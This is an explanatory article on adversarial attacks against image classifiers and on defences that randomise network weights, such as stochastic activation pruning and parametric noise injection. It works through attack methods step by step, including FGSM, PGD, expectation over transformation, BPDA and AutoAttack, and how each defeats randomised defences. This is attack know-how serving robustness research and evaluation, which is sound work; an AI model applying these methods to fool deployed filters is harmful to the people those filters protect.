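# Random weight perturbation and random rank reduction as defences for image classifiers

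## Adversarial images, noisy images and randomised weights

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "aeroplane". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Someone who knows the weights can make the network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels as an airliner after such a change.

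One family of defences randomises the network's weights. Some of these defences add noise to the weights, while others build a layer's weights from a limited number of components and delete some of them at random. The randomness may apply only during training or continue while the network is in use, which greatly affects how to test the defence.

### The attacker's problem

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which the network receives as a list of 3,072 numbers. Below, x is this list, y is the correct label and w is the network's weights. The network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The loss, L(w, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is close to zero when the network is confident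 and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many images.

An attacker uses the same calculus with the roles swapped. The weights stay put, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, or input gradient. For each of the 3,072 values it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker then wants the change δ that solves

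$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i} L(w, x+\delta, y)$$

where ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any one value may move. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the cheapest way to attempt this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

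$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x, y))$$

The attack computes one gradient, then moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images when the budget was a quarter of the brightness range. That budget is large, but the digits are still easy to read.

A single step is a crude answer, because the gradient at x describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

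$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y))\big)$$

The clip operation moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. A point with a much higher loss could still exist, but an attacker following gradients from a random start seems unlikely to find it.

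All of this assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. They borrow this from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep the key secret. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence under test, because a standard attack at its default settings may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. One such reason is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. The per-pixel budget is artificial, but Carlini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a network that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

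### Adversarial training and what it costs

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. In adversarial training the weights solve

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the attacked images. The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM with a large perturbation budget, the networks learned to handle FGSM images but had no resistance to PGD.

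Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network from the same paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still names AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. A defence tested only with FGSM can therefore look about twelve points more robust than it is, even when the network's gradients behave well.

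An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, which used 300 million synthetic training images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy; *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its small loss of clean accuracy is not typical. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) matched 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust ones had 7.6 points lower clean accuracy on average. A defence that achieved comparable robustness with a little randomness would be valuable because it would not require computing attacks during training.

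### Why random noise is so much easier to survive

It is tempting to think that a network which shrugs off noisy images must be well on its way to resisting adversarial ones. The simplest possible classifier shows why this is wrong. Give it one weight per pixel value and let it compute the score w·x + b, answering "cat" when the score is positive and "aeroplane" when it is negative. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who wants a lower score moves each value by ε against the sign of its weight, so that every value pushes the same way:

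$$\text{worst-case shift} = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

Now let a coin flip decide whether each value moves up or down by the same ε. Most of the pushes cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its standard deviation is

$$\text{typical random shift} = \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon \|w\|_2$$

which is ε times the Euclidean norm of the weights. Put in numbers: 3,072 values, every weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255. The attacker can shift the score by 0.96. The noise typically shifts it by 0.017, about 55 times less. An image with a score of 0.5 falls easily to the attacker, while random noise would need a draw 29 standard deviations out. The factor of 55 is √3072, and in general the ratio can reach √d for an image of d values. It is smaller when the weights are unequal (about 44 here if they follow a bell curve), but it keeps growing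 with the number of pixels.

A similar result holds for changes measured by their Euclidean length. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier withstands random noise about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. They also showed that an attacker confined to m randomly chosen directions needs a change √(d/m) times the minimum. An attacker with only 1% of the directions available therefore needs a change ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtained the √d scaling for both kinds of noise and confirmed the predictions on deep networks.

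In a linear model, a large number of pixels is enough by itself to make an attack change the output more than noise does. Deep networks are not linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues went too far in arguing that they are linear enough for the sum above to explain their adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

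The gap certainly exists in real networks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found a small successful attack for about 90% of the test images. They then hit each vulnerable image with 2,000 random changes. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on only 0.17% of those images. At five times the length the share was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%. (These are medians over the class pairs.)

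Training on noisy images does not make a network robust to adversarial images either. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a control on their MNIST network. Under FGSM, the error rate was 89.4% for the undefended version, 86.2% and 90.4% for two versions trained with random pixel noise of the same size, and 17.9% for one trained adversarially. FGSM is a weak attack, so the last figure probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training, but a weak attack is enough to show that training on noise fails as a defence. Sutton and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10, where training with even large noise left the networks about as vulnerable as before and greatly reduced their accuracy.

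These controls add noise to the pixels, though, and adding it to the weights instead could in principle push training towards a different sort of network.

### Two ways to randomise a weight matrix

Inside a network, the weights of a layer form a matrix, or a tensor, which is an array with more than two indices. Take a very small matrix and write it as a sum:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

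Each matrix on the right is a rank-one component, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank of W is the smallest number of such components that add up to W, which here is two. The component with coefficient 3 responds to what the two inputs have in common, and the component with coefficient 1 responds to the difference between them. For the input (1, 1), W returns (6, 6), which comes entirely from the first component, and for (1, −1) it returns (2, −2), which comes entirely from the second.

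Adding Gaussian noise means adding an independent bell-curve draw to each entry. One draw might give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.3 & 1.8 \\ 2.1 & 4.4 \end{pmatrix} = 3.15\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1.20\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.10\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.05\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The noise has changed both old coefficients a little and added two patterns that W did not contain. It spreads evenly over all four patterns, regardless of how much each one mattered originally. It also does not lower the rank. If W had been the common part alone, with rank one, the noise would almost surely have raised its rank to two.

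Deleting one of the two components at random does something much more drastic. What remains is either

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{or} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the layer is now blind to one kind of input. With the common part gone, (1, 1) produces (0, 0). No new patterns appear, and whichever component survives is intact.

*Tensor Dropout for Robust Learning* (Kolbeinsson, Kossaifi and colleagues, 2019) uses this second kind of randomness, keeping each component independently with probability θ. At θ = 0.8, the toy layer would stay whole on 64% of passes, lose one component on 32%, and lose both on 4%. Real layers have far more than two components, so losing any one of them matters less. The average of W over many passes is θW, which is the original layer scaled down.

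### When the randomness is on

A designer can apply either method only during training, drawing new weights at every step and fixing them afterwards. Ordinary dropout, which switches off random units of a network during training, normally works this way. With test-time randomness, the network draws new weights for every image it classifies. Kolbeinsson and colleagues reduce the rank at random both during training and when classifying images.

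When randomness is used only during training, the finished network has fixed weights. The attacker has the exact weights and gradient, and can use PGD or AutoAttack without modification. If robust accuracy has increased and gradient masking is not the reason, training has produced a better classifier.

Test-time randomness muddies this, and the linear classifier shows how. Keep all its weights at ±0.01 and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of them at every use. The gradient the attacker sees is now the noisy weight vector, and about 16% of its signs are wrong. An attack computed from a single draw therefore loses a third of its force, shifting the average score by about 0.66 where it used to manage 0.96. On paper the defence has worked. But the noise averages out to zero, so the best attack on the average score is exactly the one it was before. An attacker who averages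 the gradient over 25 draws recovers practically every sign. This averaging is the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT), and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w} \big[ L(w, x+\delta, y) \big]$$

The attack takes 25 times as much computing, but the classifier is no more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence does not increase robustness by making adversarial examples take ten seconds to generate instead of one.

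Test-time randomness is still a legitimate defence. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep fresh random draws secret, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. But randomness can also cause errors on unaltered images. In the example above, the weight noise shifts the score of a mid-grey image by about 0.28, so an unaltered image with a score of 0.5 is misclassified roughly 4% of the time, and someone who submits it twenty times has about an even chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that if a random classifier gets an image right with probability p, it gets it right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, whereas a fixed classifier gives the same answer every time. Robust accuracy measured on one draw per image does not account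 for this effect of repeated submissions.

Lucas and colleagues also repeated their attacks with the randomness switched off by fixing the random seed. The defences they tested randomise the image rather than the weights, but the same reasoning applies to randomised weights. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating model, which is meant to remove the attack as well. It kept 88% robust accuracy under a form of PGD with fresh noise each time, 67% with the same noise every time, and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic clean-up. The 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise is harder to interpret, because a second noise pattern seems unlikely to make the classifier that much better and quite likely to disrupt an attack that relies on consistent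 gradients.

RobustBench excludes randomised networks from its leaderboard on the grounds that these defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with provable guarantees. Evidence on whether random weights help therefore has to come from individual papers. A network whose weights were random in both training and use needs two tests, one with the weights frozen and one with an attack that averages over random draws of the weights.

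## Stochastic activation pruning and the tests a random network must pass

Averaging gradients over random draws is enough to attack the linear classifier above, but deep networks are harder. Researchers needed two attempts and a published correction to break one random defence, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), and what went wrong explains most of the current advice on testing random networks. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed adding SAP to an already trained network. SAP involves no retraining, so all of its randomness occurs at test time.

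### Deleting activations and deleting columns

An activation is the number that one unit of a layer passes on to the next layer. SAP turns a layer's activations h₁, …, hₘ into probabilities in proportion to their size:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

SAP then draws r activations with replacement, using these probabilities, and keeps every activation drawn at least once. Activation j is kept with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. SAP divides each kept activation by its qⱼ and sets the rest to zero, so the average over many passes is the original hⱼ.

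If a layer has four activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r = 4, they survive with probabilities of 87%, 76%, 59% and 34%, and the survivors are rescaled to 4.6, 3.9, 3.4 and 2.9. The smallest nearly triples. In general, a tiny activation that survives is rescaled to about the sum of the |hₖ| divided by r, which is the layer's average absolute activation when r = m. SAP is unbiased for each activation, but any single pass can be far from the original.

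The next layer multiplies these activations by its weight matrix W. If cⱼ is the j-th column of W, the product is

$$Wh = \sum_j h_j c_j$$

so setting hⱼ to zero has exactly the same effect as deleting column j, and dividing hⱼ by qⱼ has the same effect as scaling that column up. Pruning the second activation turns the matrix from the earlier example into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

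and its rank drops from two to one. SAP is therefore a relative of random rank reduction, except that it deletes columns rather than components of a factorisation, and a column's chance of survival depends on the image. (A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights all over the image. There the column belongs to the large matrix that represents the whole operation, and the stored weights stay as they are.)

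### The reported robustness

Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to a 20-layer network with 89.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell to 83.3% with r = m and the output averaged over several passes. Their strongest attack moved one brightness level per step, took as many steps as the budget had levels, and averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each step. They also attacked the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the SAP network.

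| Network under attack | Source of the gradients | No attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP | SAP, 10 draws per step | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| SAP | Undefended network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

With a perturbation budget of four levels, half the usual size, SAP appears to raise robust accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7%. But in the bottom row, an attacker who ignored the defence reduced accuracy to 50.8%, 26 points lower than an attacker who took it into account. Extra knowledge cannot make the best possible attack worse, so SAP's robust accuracy was at most 50.8%, and the 76.7% was the result of a weak attack. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to noise in the attack on SAP. That explanation looks right, but it undermines the headline result.

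The SAP paper also tested randomising the trained network's weights by adding Gaussian noise, multiplying by Gaussian noise, and pruning weights with the same sampling rule. None of these gave any visible robustness, and the paper left open why SAP should work when they did not. SAP probably did not work either, and only appeared to because its noise happened to do more damage to the attacker's gradients.

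### An attack and its erratum

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked SAP in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They also averaged 10 gradients at each step, but ran the attack until it converged. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015, about four brightness levels, and to 0% at ε = 0.031, about eight. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image all ten times, accuracy at ε = 0.031 stayed below 10%.

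The attack that seemed to settle the matter had targeted the wrong network. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one of SAP's designers and one of its attackers, explain that the re-implementation left out the averaging of the output over 100 passes. Without averaging, accuracy on clean images was too low at the prescribed r = m, so the re-implementation used r = 2m to bring it back to about 83%. This change removes much of the randomness. In a wide layer with equal activations, it raises the share of activations that survive pruning from 63% to 86%.

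The averaging attack succeeded on fewer than half the images against SAP as its designers specified it, even after more than 10,000 steps at ε = 0.031. The attack now had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. But images made to produce a particular wrong label on the undefended network also did so on SAP 70% of the time. This led Dhillon and Carlini to change how they computed the gradient, which reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

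The original conclusion about SAP was right, but an attack that averaged over 10 draws was not enough to establish it. A careful tester who ran only that attack on the correct network would have reported substantial robustness.

### What an average costs

The EOT estimate of the gradient from K independent draws w₁, …, w_K is

$$\hat g_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(w_k, x, y)$$

Write μ for the true mean gradient and V for the variance of a single draw, meaning the expected squared length of its deviation from μ. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, use the standard result for the error of the estimate:

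$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_K - \mu\|^2 = \frac{V}{K}$$

Suppose the mean gradient has squared length 1 and the total variance V is 99. A single draw then has an expected squared length of 100. Two independent draws share only the mean, so their expected inner product is 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is around 1/100. They are almost perpendicular, a property that some recent defences are designed to produce. Averaging ten draws leaves an expected squared error of 9.9, almost ten times the squared length of the mean gradient.

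| Draws K | Error V/K | Cosine with the true gradient | Share of the full push in one sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 96% |

The last column assumes the mean gradient is spread evenly over the pixels and that the noise is Gaussian. A pixel with the wrong sign moves the loss the wrong way, so when 62% of the signs are correct, the net change in the loss is only about 25% of what it would be if all of them were.

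PGD does some averaging because every step uses new draws. The attack in the SAP paper could hardly benefit from this, because it took four steps of one level with a budget of four levels, so a single wrong sign kept a pixel from reaching the edge of the budget. With the numbers above and ten draws per step, such an attack gets 25% of the full push. Over hundreds of steps, the pixels drift towards the correct edge and the attack gets about 65%, or 81% with steps half as large. This calculation treats the loss as linear. A real network's mean gradient changes as the image moves, which may be part of why 10,000 steps were not enough against SAP.

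More draws take more computing time. Dhillon and colleagues estimate that a single gradient for 512 images would take about 0.6 hours on eight GPUs with 100 draws, and six hours with 1,000. This tempts testers to stop early, which can substantially overstate robust accuracy, as two recent results show. *DRIFT* (2025) puts randomised filters in front of a classifier. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell by about 19 points between 5 and 20 draws, including 6.3 points between 10 and 20. DIGN adds noise to the image and trains small extra modules inside the network to cope with it. Ye and colleagues measured its robust accuracy without the final smoothing filter as 74.90% with 5 draws, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Accuracy was still falling at the highest number of draws in both tests, so the final figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

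Adding steps in such a test does not replace adding draws. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that accuracy fell from 79.80% with 10 steps of PGD to 76.10% with 100, and interprets the steady decline as consistent with informative gradients. Every run used 5 draws per step, so the test gives little evidence of how 20 or 100 draws would affect accuracy.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies defences of the same type as DiffPure, raises a more basic objection to EOT. The attacker builds a perturbation on one set of draws and the defender classifies it with another, so EOT is in effect a transfer attack. Perturbations built under different random draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Attacks built on one fixed draw and tested on another gave about the same robustness as earlier evaluations had reported. This mismatch does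 protect the classifier if the defender can keep the draws secret, but it does not mean that any individual fixed network is hard to fool.

### Borrowing a gradient from a fixed network

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) finally broke SAP. The attack computes the loss with the real network in the forward pass, then replaces a problematic operation with a smoother approximation in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Athalye and colleagues designed it for operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Against SAP, the attack drops activations as usual in the forward pass but drops none in the backward pass.

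This works because SAP leaves every activation unchanged on average, so the undefended network behaves much like the average SAP network. The undefended network's gradient is slightly wrong, but it has no sampling noise. A fixed gradient with squared error B is a better estimate than an average of K draws whenever B < V/K. In the example above, with ten draws, any fixed gradient with a squared error below 9.9 would be better, a condition that is very easy to meet.

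The approach extends easily to random weights. If the defence adds noise, the stand-in is the network without the noise. If it deletes components at random, the stand-in keeps them all and scales them by the keep probability θ. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack weaker, so a tester should run both BPDA and EOT and keep the result of the stronger attack on each image.

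Like SAP, the networks tested in *QShield* (2026) lose more accuracy to attacks that use another network's gradients than to attacks that use their own. These networks combine ordinary layers with a randomised quantum circuit. On MNIST, EOT attacks run directly on the random networks left a robust accuracy of 8.1–12.2%, while the same attack computed on fixed variants and then transferred left 5.9–10.7%.

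### AutoAttack for random networks

A tester who designs the attack by hand can also tune it badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove the need for manual tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with a step size of 2ε and halve it when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss.

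One version uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is extremely confident. The other uses a ratio of class scores. With z_y the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ the highest scores in order, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing here, so inflated confidence cannot make the gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses only the network's output scores. It tries random changes and keeps those that help.

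Croce and Hein modify their procedure for random networks. They average 20 gradients at every PGD step and leave out FAB, because its images are so close to the boundary that a new random draw can easily undo them. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. They then evaluate the resulting images over five runs and report the mean. They ran nine tests on six random networks from three earlier papers, testing three of the networks at two budgets. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.9%. For some of these networks, they attacked a nearly deterministic variant without averaging and reused the images, so gradients from a different network were again sufficient.

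AutoAttack is a minimum standard for a random network. In the released software, its "random" mode contains only the two PGD attacks with 20 draws, so a tester has to run Square Attack separately. With the variance in the example above, 20 draws would give a gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.41 to the true gradient. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) ran the standard set of attacks with 10 draws on classifiers that randomly transform the image, and found them much weaker than a plain EOT attack. It still reported that the random transformations gave substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, but not on a dataset of larger photographs.

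### Signs that an attack is failing

Nobody can prove by experiment that no better attack exists, but some results show that one must. An attacker with a budget of eight levels is free to use only four, so if accuracy is higher at eight levels than at four, the attack at eight has failed. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists several results of this kind:

- a single gradient step does better than many small ones;
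- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the change still leaves some images correctly classified;
- trying a huge number of random changes finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

The row of the SAP table with gradients from the undefended network suggests another sign, that a transferred attack does better than a direct one. Some of these signs also appear in the published results of defensive tensorization, which reduces the rank of every convolutional layer at random. Small reversals mean little by themselves, because an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 test images has a standard error of about 1.4 points even before accounting for the network's own randomness.

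Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the black-box comparison into AutoAttack. The software prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The rule was prompted by k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, with much of the drop due to Square Attack, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, screens for the same discrepancy but sets its threshold at 0.15. If that means 15 percentage points, as it appears to, the tool would pass many networks that AutoAttack flags.

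Black-box attacks avoid misleading gradients but are still affected by noise. Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing two losses, and on a random network the comparison can be wrong by chance. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) exploits this by multiplying all the class scores by a random factor at each query, which makes the scores unreliable without changing the predicted label. Square Attack with up to 10 averaged queries per comparison reached a success rate of almost 80% against one competing random defence and 70% against two others, but did considerably worse against random scaling. Such a defence changes only what the attacker can measure, so an attacker can get past it by measuring something else. The ratio loss in AutoAttack, for example, should cancel the random factor exactly, without any averaging.

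### Average accuracy and repeated attempts

Even with a perfect attack, "robust accuracy" is ambiguous for a random network. Suppose three networks each classify attacked images correctly 70% of the time on average. The first is effectively deterministic, right on 70% of the images and wrong on the rest. The second gets half of the images right with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. The third gets every image right with probability 0.7. If the attacker submits each image ten times, the results are very different:

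| Network | Mean over draws | Right all ten times | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.5 | 70% | 17.5% | 99.95% |
| Every image at 0.7 | 70% | 2.8% | over 99.99% |

The middle column of results applies when the attacker needs only one mistake from the classifier, for instance to get a banned picture past a filter. The mean suits an attacker who gets one attempt. The last column uses the ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues applied to SAP, which is extremely generous to the defender. Accuracy below 10% under that rule means the attacked images fooled their version of SAP almost regardless of the draw.

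Papers do not always keep these measures apart. Ye and colleagues report 79.57% for DIGN under 20 steps of PGD, averaged over 16 fresh draws for each finished attack. Their AutoAttack figure of 76.11% comes from the software's running tally, which counts an image as misclassified once any attack has broken it and does not test it again. Part of the difference may come from the counting method rather than the strength of the attacks.

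SAP in its correct form largely avoids the problem of repeated attempts, because an average over 100 passes gives nearly the same answer each time. However, this takes 100 times as much computing for every image, and the attacker then faces a nearly fixed classifier whose gradient takes a lot of computing to estimate.

### The yardstick

Croce and colleagues cite the ambiguity in what to count as one reason for keeping random networks off the RobustBench leaderboard. They also point out that EOT is sometimes insufficient. They accept that randomness can improve robustness, and say they would admit random networks if a reliable standard test became available.

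Among fixed networks, the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is still 73.71%. The second-place entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but BPDA reduced this to 73.10%. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They trained a large transformer, a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another, on adversarial examples made largely from synthetic images.

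The 2026 results for random defences, 76.10% and 76.11%, are slightly higher than any of these. DIGN reaches this level with only about six million weights, starting from an adversarially trained network that scores 46.99% under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues also tested the modified network without its smoothing filter. Its robust accuracy was 69.99% with noise and 37.38% without, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Training had made the noise-free network about ten points less robust than the one they started with, so the whole gain depends on noise at test time. Without the filter, robust accuracy was still falling at 30 draws.

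## Parametric noise injection: learned Gaussian noise on the weights

The SAP paper's failed experiment with Gaussian noise used the same amount of noise in every layer, on a network that had not been trained with noise. Random self-ensemble, published the same year, adds Gaussian noise of a hand-picked size before each convolutional layer during both training and testing, and averages several passes at test time. *Parametric Noise Injection* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) lists its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 87.5% on clean images and 40% under PGD. The paper's own defence, parametric noise injection (PNI), learns the amount of noise during training and combines noise injection with adversarial training.

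### How training sets the noise

On every pass, PNI computes the standard deviation σ of a layer's weights, draws a number ηᵢ from a Gaussian with that standard deviation for each weight, and uses

$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

in place of wᵢ. The coefficient α is one number per layer. It starts at 0.25 and then changes by gradient descent along with the weights. Tying the noise to σ means that a layer cannot drown it out by making all its weights larger. The noise stays on at test time.

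The training loss is an equal mix of clean and attacked images:

$$L' = \tfrac12 L(\tilde w, x, y) + \tfrac12 L(\tilde w, x', y)$$

where x′ comes from seven steps of PGD against the noisy network. The gradient for α follows from the chain rule. Raising α by a little moves weight i by ηᵢ times as much, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde w_i}\,\eta_i$$

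On any one pass this sum can have either sign. For a smooth loss, a standard identity for Gaussian variables gives its average over draws:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right] = \alpha\,\sigma^2\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \tilde w_i^2}\right]$$

The sum of second derivatives measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Ordinary training brings the weights close to a minimum of the loss, where the sum is positive, so gradient descent keeps shrinking α. When He and colleagues used ordinary training on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with about 270,000 weights, every layer's α ended at 0.009 or less, and PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

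The attacked half of the loss must therefore keep α from shrinking. He and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which too much noise harms accuracy on all images and too little does not regularise the network, so it fits its training data too closely. The formula suggests another explanation, less favourable to the method. PGD chooses x′ to have a high loss under one particular draw of the weights, and moving the weights away from that draw may well lower the loss. If it does, the curvature is negative and α grows because the noise weakens the attack.

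A failed variant of PNI fits this explanation. It generated x′ without noise, so the attack targeted the noise-free weights and any noise moved the network away from them. In one layer α rose to 5.856, almost six times the spread of the weights, while in the other 19 layers it stayed at 0.006 or below. Clean accuracy was 71.00% and accuracy under PGD was 18.11%. He and colleagues attribute the high α to a probable gradient explosion, which is also possible.

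Even in the successful version, most layers learned almost no noise, and most of the randomness comes from the fifth layer. Twelve of the 20 layers ended with α below 0.01 and three more between 0.02 and 0.04. The first five layers had α values of 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097 and 0.771. If a layer's weights average roughly zero, two independent draws of its noisy weights have a correlation of 1/(1 + α²), which is 0.63 for the fifth layer and at least 0.98 for all the others.

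### Results with the noise on and off

He and colleagues tested ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with seven steps of PGD and one draw of the noise per step.

| Training | Noise at test time | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with PNI | on | 92.11% | 14.08% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, no noise | none | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |
| Adversarial, PNI left out of the attacks | on | 71.00% | 26.34% | 18.11% |
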